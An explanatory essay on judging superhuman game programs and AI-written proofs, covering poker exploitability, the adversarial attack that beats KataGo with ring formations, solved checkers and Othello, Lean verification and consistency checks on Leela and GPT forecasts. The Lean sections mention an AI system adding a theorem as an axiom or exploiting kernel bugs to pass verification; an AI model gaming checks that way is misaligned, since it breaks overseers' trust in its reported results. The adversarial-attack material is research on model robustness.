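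John Romein and Henri Bal solved the whole game of awari, in which players move seeds between pits, and used the solution to check moves that two leading programs had played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. One program had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time and the other 87%, according to Husna and Müller, though people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

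## Can a program that beats every known opponent still lose badly?

A program's average result depends on which opponents it played. Suppose a Go program loses whenever a certain formation appears on the board and wins otherwise. If the formation appears in one ordinary game in 1,000, the program has about a 37% chance of winning 1,000 ordinary games in a row (0.999^1000). But an opponent who can create the formation in nine games out of ten will beat the program that often.

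*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates the difference between average and worst-case results with a choice between two chess moves. The first wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies. The second loses a queen after one reply and wins a rook after all the others. If a pawn is worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the opponent has 30 possible replies, the second move gains an average of (29 × 5 − 9)/30 ≈ 4.5 against an opponent who replies at random. That is much better than the 1 gained by the first move, but the second move loses 9 against an opponent who finds the best reply.

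### Best responses and exploitability

The best response to a strategy is the opposing strategy that does best against it on average. The value of a game is the average result when both sides play optimally. A strategy's exploitability is that value minus the strategy's average result against its best response. The value is zero in rock-paper-scissors, and in two-player poker if the players alternate seats, so exploitability in these games is the average loss to the best response.

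Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The opponent's best response is to play paper every time, which gains an average of 0.25 per round, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, because every reply wins as often as it loses.

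A tournament can rank these two players in the wrong order. If all their opponents play scissors 50% of the time and rock and paper 25% each, the player who favours rock wins an average of 0.0625 per round, while the unexploitable player only breaks even. The player who favours rock beats every opponent in the tournament, but would lose an average of 0.25 per round to a newcomer who always played paper.

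### Looking for weaknesses in poker programs

To compute exploitability exactly, researchers have to work through every situation an opponent could create. They can do this for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The program Cepheus has essentially solved this game. No-limit hold'em lets players choose their bet sizes and has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for an exact calculation.

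Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore looked for a lower bound. Their method, local best response, plays ordinary hands against a program. It can't see the program's cards, but it does know how often the program would take each action with any cards it might hold. On each turn, local best response

1. updates the probability of every hand the program could hold, given what the program has just done;
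2. estimates the average gain from each action, assuming that nobody bets again after the program's reply;
3. takes the action with the highest estimate, or folds if every other action would lose money on average.

For example, suppose the program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a bet, the chance that it has a strong hand is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If the pot now holds 300 chips, calling costs 100, and local best response has a 40% chance of winning, a call gains 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = 60 chips on average.

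A true best response would usually win more than local best response, because it would plan further ahead. Local best response is itself a legal way to play poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response. Its win rate is therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from luck in the test hands. The table shows the highest win rates local best response achieved against three programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

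| Program | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,789 mbb/g |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 mbb/g |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 mbb/g |
| A player who folds every hand | 750 mbb/g |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, giving up the big blind in half the hands and the small blind, which is half as large, in the other half. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition, yet each would lose more than four times that amount against the opponent best able to exploit it.

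The competition results did not show this, since less than 24 mbb/g separated the top three programs. All three treated similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve, and Lisý and Bowling attribute much of the exploitability to this simplification. A program that makes the same simplification is probably bad at exploiting it in others.

Head-to-head results are a poor guide to exploitability, even where researchers can measure both. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier work on limit hold'em found no discernible relationship between them. It also reports that in no-limit hold'em, Slumbot and Act1 were statistically indistinguishable in direct play, but Act1 was 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable according to local best response. However, the highest figures for the two programs differ by only about 700 mbb/g, and both are lower bounds, so Act1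 could be the more exploitable of the two.

### When the search finds nothing

Moravčík and colleagues' program DeepStack recalculates its strategy at every decision instead of solving a simplified game in advance. In 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 486 mbb/g after a correction for luck. It also beat local best response in all four versions of the test, by between 383 and 775 mbb/g. The test found no weakness, but Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this does "not prove that DeepStack is flawless".

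In one experiment, Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished between all possible hands but had planned for only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb/g to it when limited to those sizes, although a full best response with the same limit would have won 90 mbb/g. Local best response won 2,403 mbb/g when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds of betting, which exposed serious flaws that the first test had missed.

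Giving the search more options can also make it worse. Local best response won only 763 mbb/g from Slumbot when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 3,763 mbb/g when it had to wait until the third round. Because it looks only one action ahead, it tended to bet too early, before it had much information about Slumbot's cards.

DeepStack did better than these programs under the same conditions, winning 775 mbb/g when local best response had all 56 sizes in the last two rounds. There is also a theoretical reason to expect low exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues proved that, for their general method,

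exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε limits the error in the neural network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of calculation at each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. However, the proof doesn't cover DeepStack as it actually played, because it considered only a few bet sizes in order to keep up with human opponents. Nobody knows its real exploitability.

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues replaced the fixed rules of local best response with a neural network that learns to beat one particular opponent. In a version of hold'em with few bet sizes, each method missed weaknesses that the other caught. Against a player who acts at random, the network found 98.9% of the exploitability and local best response found 64.6%. Against a player who always calls, the network found only 69% and local best response found 99.1%.

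Timbers and colleagues also tried the method on a chess program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. The method learned to beat a version from early in training, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Those later versions were still weak, since the program could not beat Stockfish above level 5 of its adjustable strength settings. The researchers think the method failed because it never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. A tester who relied on this method alone would have found no weakness in a program that ordinary Stockfish could beat.

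### How an adversary beat KataGo

In Go, a similar search found a serious weakness in KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random neural network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

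An untrained adversary would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, although human players would have removed its hopeless stones and given KataGo the win. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another adversary.

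The second adversary wins by capturing stones. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
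|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched KataGo. Without the patch, the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, where it is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be luck.

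The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. The project's page *Human games* notes that the test was imperfect because the adversary predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. Even so, no single rating can describe both results. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which would make it far stronger than KataGo and any human, including Wang.

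People can use the winning plan too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and played it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a large enough advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

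The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. These win rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to novices. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same plan.

People had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that such positions rarely occur in human games, although a player can reliably create them with a simple strategy. Playing more ordinary games would therefore have been a very slow way to find the problem.

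### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings as starting points for a small share of its training games. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a newer KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained adversaries to defeat each finished program.

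| Defence | Search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

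All but one of these attacks used rings. In the exception (the 91% in the first row), KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

The result for the vision transformer helps narrow down the cause. David Wu, who created KataGo, had suggested that its network counts the empty points next to a group by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the totals could go round and count the same points more than once. Wu thought the network's design encouraged this shortcut, because each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. Vision transformers don't have this restriction, but the new program had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

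The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, and the new adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% of its games against a much deeper search, and training it took only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might still solve the problem.

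In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against the program KataGo by 2–1. He started each game with two extra stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns.

Shin avoided fights and protected his early lead rather than trying to trick KataGo. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes this strategy in its report on the second game. In the third game he started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained roughly seven points on him. It seems very likely that two extra stones are enough to force a win. If so, KataGo may have lost without making any errors, but Shin must have made at least one in the game he lost.

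In August Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) describes the method as making chaotic moves and letting the program follow along until it collapses. This resembles what Pelrine did, but a remark in a livestream is much weaker evidence than a series of published games. We can't estimate from Shin's match or Ke's remark how often a newly trained adversary would beat the current KataGo.

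### Is KataGo still superhuman?

Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on whether the word describes a program's average performance or its worst. KataGo easily qualifies if it only has to do better than people in the kinds of games that normally occur. But if a program must also hold up against people who deliberately look for its weaknesses, the versions that Pelrine beat do not qualify. An explainer about the attack took this second view in its title, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

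In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu says strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the attacks, now calls these programs "typically superhuman".

A computer found the winning plan, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, but Pelrine had to remember the general plan and adapt it to each new game without help. Defenders of the average-case reading can object that he was only carrying out another program's idea, but chess players also prepare with computers and get full credit for their wins.

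KataGo was also frozen, so it couldn't learn from its losses. A human champion who lost to the same trick several times would start to avoid it, and nobody can play millions of practice games against a fixed copy of a champion. People might also have hidden weaknesses that such a search would find. However, amateurs can easily handle the ring positions that defeat KataGo, so people don't share this particular weakness.

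Worst-case performance can also be too harsh a measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The right opponent beats either program every time, so both are as exploitable as possible, but the first is obviously better. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find a winning strategy.

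Tseng and colleagues use three standards that take this into account: whether a program can be tricked into game-losing blunders that a person would not make, how much computing power it takes to train a successful adversary, and whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by thinking longer. After nine rounds of training, KataGo fails the first standard. It does poorly on the second, because the adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computing power to train as KataGo did. Results on the third are mixed, because more search nearly stopped that adversary but not the last one in the series.

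Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can mostly rely on its average strength, because these rings are rare. The worst case matters more to anyone who bets money on it against strangers, because a stranger can learn the winning plan from published games.

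## When has a problem been solved, and who can check it?

The checkers program Chinook was the best player in the world about ten years before anyone could prove how a perfect game ends. A team at the University of Alberta began building it in 1989. In 1992 it played Marion Tinsley for the world title and lost, with two wins, four losses and 33 draws. Tinsley had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. A rematch in 1994 stopped after six draws because Tinsley fell ill, and in 1995 Chinook beat Don Lafferty with one win and 31 draws. Chinook lost none of those last 38 games, but by the 3/n rule its loss rate could have been as high as about 8%, and its error rate could have been higher.

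A solution guarantees a result against every possible opponent. Chinook's developers obtained one for checkers. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes a strategy that never loses from the starting position, whichever colour the program plays, so checkers is a draw with perfect play.

### How two searches met in checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. They worked backward to build tables of the exact value (win, loss or draw) of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, as others have done for chess endings. These tables cover only one position in 13 million, but games reach them quickly because captures are compulsory. Other programs worked forward from the start, building a tree of moves and replies until every line that mattered had a proven result.

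Players number the squares from 1 to 32, so 9–13 is a move from square 9 to square 13. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. To prove a draw, the team had to show that Black can avoid losing with at least one of these moves but can't force a win with any of them.

| Black's first move | What the team proved | Openings solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Black gets at least a draw against each of White's seven replies, and one reply gives White a draw | 7 |
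| Five other moves | In each case, one White reply gets at least a draw | 5 |
| 12–16 | White's reply 24–19 gets at least a draw against each of Black's seven next moves | 7 |

These 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings were enough for the proof. If one White reply stops a Black move from winning, the values of White's other replies can't change the result. The proof therefore leaves the exact value of many openings unknown, which matters in tournaments, where players start from a randomly chosen three-move opening.

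Chinook helped build the proof, even though its estimates could be wrong. When a position was too far from the tables to solve at once, Chinook estimated who was ahead. The proof program first treated estimates above a threshold as wins and those below the opposite threshold as losses, and completed a provisional proof on that basis. It then repeatedly raised the threshold and searched further until only proven wins and losses counted. A bad estimate could waste computing time, but the finished proof doesn't depend on any estimates.

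The forward search examined about 10^14 positions. The team stored only the top of the tree, about ten million positions, because the whole tree would have filled tens of terabytes. Anyone who follows a line past the stored positions has to wait about two minutes while a program recomputes the rest.

No one can read a proof of this size. The team checked its results for consistency, had some of the computations independently verified, and compared the main lines with published human analysis, finding errors only in the human analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a single wrong value 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. This is a good reason to believe that checkers is a draw, but a weaker one to believe that the program never loses. If the tree wrongly listed a lost position as a draw, the game could still be a draw because the program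 might have had a safe alternative earlier, but an opponent who steered the program into that position could beat it.

### Othello and the strong program inside the proof

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Four squares are full at the start and each move fills one more. A position with 50 empty squares therefore arises after ten moves, and one with 36 empty squares after 24. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used these two stages to divide the game, which has about 10^28 positions, into manageable pieces. Takizawa

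1. listed every position with 50 empty squares and a legal move, counting symmetrical positions once, which gave 2,958,551 positions;
2. had Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, evaluate each for ten seconds, and for longer if it looked close to a draw;
3. used the evaluations to pick 2,587 positions whose predicted values, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw;
4. picked positions with 36 empty squares that would prove each of those predictions in the same way;
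5. had Edax search those positions to the end of the game, and returned to step 4 whenever a result differed from its estimate.

The last step covered 1,505,367,525 positions, and Edax examined about a billion further positions for each. In most cases, Edax only had to show that one side would win by at least three discs, rather than find the exact score, so it could skip any line of play that would only change the size of the win.

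Edax thus both estimated which positions were worth solving and solved them exactly. A mistake in the estimates would only waste time, but a mistake in solving could invalidate the proof. Edax normally skips unpromising moves to save time, but its author, Delorme (2023), explained in *Othello is solved (weakly)* that it doesn't do this when it solves a position to the end. Delorme had tested this part of the program on thousands of positions and was "pretty sure" it was correct.

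Since Othello's starting position is a draw, the loser of every game that began there made at least one error, even in games played long before Othello was solved. Expert players had already predicted the draw, and all 2,587 predictions that Takizawa chose were right, so people and programs understood the opening well.

Edax was less reliable deeper in the game. Some positions that it rated as clearly won for one side took a very long time to solve, and Takizawa suspects that its estimates have large systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. Much of the computing time went into positions that already looked decided. Skipping them would have saved most of that time, but the result would have been a very well-informed guess instead of a proof.

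Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria for weakly solving". Some positions still need a lot of computing during play, and the program may fail to win after an opponent's blunder. Takizawa later defined a stronger standard that rules out this failure. A game is semi-strongly solved if the program can give the exact value and a best move for every position it can reach by following its own fixed choice of best moves, however badly the opponent plays (Takizawa, 2024, *Semi-Strongly Solved*). Takizawa has met this standard for Othello on a 6×6 board, but not on the full-size board.

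### Who has checked the Othello result?

*Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, noted soon after the announcement that nobody had yet refereed the work or verified it independently. Later that month Delorme read Takizawa's changes to Edax and approved them. His approval is useful evidence because few people know the program better, but it doesn't replace repeating the computation.

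Takizawa published the code and the raw results, so others can repeat the computation. Edax examines about 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of processor speed. At that rate, a single 3-gigahertz core would take about 1,300 years to repeat it all, and a cluster of 10,000 such cores would take about seven weeks.

Checking a random sample takes much less computation but isn't a substitute for checking every position. One core could recompute 1,000 of the 1.5 billion positions in about eight hours. If all 1,000 were right, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about 0.3%, but up to 4.5 million positions could still be wrong. That error rate would be excellent in most applications, but a proof requires every position it relies on to be right.

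### Poker, solved to within a tolerance

A perfect poker strategy involves choosing some actions at random, and it secures the value of the game only on average. A computed strategy can keep getting closer to that value without ever reaching it, so somebody has to decide how close it must get for the game to count as solved.

Cepheus, the program for two-player limit hold'em, found its strategy by playing against itself. For each action in each situation, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more it would have won by always taking that action. It then chose actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If raising had a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −20, it would raise 75% of the time, call 25% and never fold. It would also reset the −20 to zero, so that it could start folding again as soon as folding became worthwhile. After 1,579 rounds, which took 200 computers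 68.5 days, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g.

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed that figure with a separate program that finds the best response to the finished strategy. They had skipped a step that usually makes this kind of method converge, because they had noticed that in practice it converged anyway. Skipping the step doesn't undermine the result, because the exploitability calculation measures the strategy itself, regardless of how Cepheus found it.

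To decide whether 0.986 was low enough, they imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always using the best response to Cepheus. That person plays

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, so the standard error of the average is

5,000/√61,320,000 ≈ 0.64 mbb/g.

A normally distributed result falls more than 1.64 standard errors below its expected value one time in 20. So if Cepheus lost 1.64 × 0.64 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g on average, its opponent would have a one-in-20 chance of finishing the 70 years without a profit. Bowling and colleagues rounded this threshold to 1 mbb/g and called the game "essentially weakly solved" because Cepheus's average loss was below it.

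Under this criterion, a lifetime of play could still reveal that Cepheus is imperfect. The opponent wins 0.986 mbb/g on average and needs more than 1.05 to show the imperfection at the 95% level. With luck, the opponent would exceed 1.05 in about 46% of such lifetimes. The criterion also depends on how fast people play. A computer playing 1,000 hands a second would play a lifetime's worth of hands in 17 hours. If AIVAT, the method for removing luck from poker results, reduced the standard deviation by 85% as it did in another match, even a human player would need only about 19 months.

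Strictly speaking, limit hold'em isn't weakly solved, because a weak solution secures the full value of the game. But "essentially solved" is a much stronger claim than "unbeaten", because it limits how much any opponent can win. The approximation is also good enough to settle some questions about the game. Players had long believed that the dealer has an advantage, and Bowling and colleagues proved it by showing that the advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g.

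Cepheus also made it possible to see how older programs do against an almost perfect opponent.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, although it was much easier to exploit. Cepheus won only about 4% of what the best response would have won from the 2009 program, because Cepheus plays safely against everyone and doesn't adapt to an opponent's weaknesses. A narrow loss to a perfect player is therefore poor evidence that a program is nearly perfect.

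### Certificates and computer-checked proofs

A certificate is evidence attached to an answer that lets other people check it without trusting whoever produced it. For example, the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051 is a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime. Finding the two factors takes some work, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

Solved games rarely have such convenient certificates. In the paper on semi-strong solving, Takizawa distinguishes the table a program needs to play from the additional information somebody else needs to verify the table. For full-size Othello, verification means repeating a large part of the search.

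Mathematical proofs can be long too, but a computer can check those written in Lean. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. Lecture notes from MIT explain that the kernel is the only component users have to trust, and classify everything else, including code from language models, as "untrusted search".

OpenAI's October 2026 release contained a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture and a Lean version of the proof. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of k labels. Each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. Some games have a solution that satisfies almost all the constraints, while in others no solution satisfies more than a tiny fraction. The conjecture is that, however strictly we define "almost all" and "tiny", there is a number of labels for which telling these two kinds apart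 is NP-hard. This means that no fast algorithm can tell them apart unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives.

The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had yet understood the proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward proving the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The proof relies on a new construction that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". Experts normally have to understand a proof before they can be confident it is correct. Here the Lean version first provided strong evidence that the proof was correct, and experts worked to understand it afterwards.

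A Lean proof certifies a single theorem, so it doesn't show whether the model's other answers are right. The checkers proof covers more of the program's behaviour, because it includes a reply to everything an opponent can do from the starting position.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a failed attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

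for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful, but nobody can prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake.

A misstatement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgot to require that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a one-line proof. The Unique Games Conjecture has to hold for arbitrarily small tolerances. A formal version that required it to hold only for some tolerances would be a much weaker result that people have already proved.

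People who want to rule out such mistakes have to read the statement and all the definitions it uses, which is often easy, but not always. Xena's example is a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which a reader needs to check only the 5,600 or so that contain the relevant definitions. Even so, as of November 2026 the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the statement was right was that a system had proved it, because a missing group would have made the theorem false. But the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove.

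Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code doesn't state that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved more than this. But a reader who sees a Lean file next to the paper could easily assume that a computer has checked the main claim.

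Software can help check a proof once people have agreed on the statement. Lean's tool Comparator takes the agreed statement from one file and the proposed proof from another, so the prover can't quietly change the statement. It also takes a list of permitted axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without justification. Without that list, an AI system could add the theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one step. Lean also hosts a public leaderboard for AI-written proofs, which divides the work in the same way, with careful review for new problem statements and automatic verification for solutions.

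### Can the checker be wrong?

The kernel is a program too, and in 2026 AI agents became very good at finding bugs in it. Certain kinds of bug would let it accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried AI systems might exploit such bugs when they couldn't find a real proof, although Breitner had seen no system do so without being asked.

People usually check a proof with several independently written kernels, in the hope that they don't share a bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes a command that runs the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so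 a bug there would matter only if it let an error in this particular proof through. A fault in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models had written, and people who wanted to check it turned to con-leche. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2. The proof covers a more general version and takes 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

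Proofs of this length are beginning to exceed what ordinary computers can check. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and warns that the current way of using external kernels doesn't work at that scale. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only after Anthropic provided access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

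## How can errors be found when nobody knows the right answer?

Most answers come without a proof or a table to check them against. We can still catch some errors by asking related questions and comparing the answers. If a forecaster gives a team a 40% chance of reaching a final and a 50% chance of winning it, we can tell that at least one number is wrong without knowing how good the team is, because a team can't win a final without reaching it.

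Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr tried such consistency checks on chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They start with a rule that any correct set of answers must obey, then look for answers that break it. If the rule holds, a violation proves that the system made an error, but it usually doesn't show which answer is wrong.

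### Chess positions that must have equal values

Fluri and colleagues checked whether Leela's ratings of positions, which run from −1 to +1, obey four rules:

- Mirroring: if White and Black swap positions and the turn passes to the other side, the rating should stay the same.
- Rotation and reflection: without pawns or castling, turning or flipping the board should change nothing.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the value.
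- Recommended move: the value should stay almost the same after Leela plays the move it considers best.

The table shows how often Leela's ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount, with a search of 400 positions.

| Rule | Positions tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
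| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If two positions have the same value and Leela's ratings differ by 0.5, at least one rating is off by 0.25 or more. About 180 of the rotated or reflected positions had differences that large. Tablebases could not have found these errors, because the positions had eight pieces and tablebases cover at most seven.

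Leela may rate a position wrongly and still recommend a good move. But in one position from a master-level game, it recommended a move for Black that let White force checkmate. Its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after that move.

Searching eight times as many positions made violations only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the largest differences. With a search of 1,600 positions, the algorithm found differences above 0.75 up to nine times as often as random sampling. A low violation rate in random positions therefore doesn't mean violations are hard to find on purpose.

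### A forecaster who is certain to lose money

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. By those numbers, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents is fair for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If the forecaster buys both tickets for $1.10, exactly one will pay out, so the forecaster gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever happens.

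Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from such sure losses if and only if it fits a single probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. In this example it is 5 cents, because the two $1 tickets count as $2 of stakes.

The size of the inconsistency also sets a minimum on the error. If the event's correct probability is q, the two forecasts are wrong by |0.6 − q| and |0.5 − (1 − q)|. These errors add up to at least 0.1, so at least one forecast is off by 5 percentage points or more. The inconsistency doesn't set a maximum. If q is 90%, the forecasts are off by 30 and 40 percentage points, although the bettor's guaranteed profit is the same.

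Fluri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in forecasts by two OpenAI models that were current in 2023. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2. For an event and its negation, they counted a violation if the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | Tests | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation must add up to 100% | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% |
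| Rewording a question must not change the forecast | 104 questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can move in only one direction | 50 questions | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule | 51 sets | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule covers questions such as what the men's 100-metre world record will be in 2025, 2028 and later years. A forecast that the record will get slower must be wrong somewhere. Bayes' rule says that the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A. GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, the most complicated of the rules.

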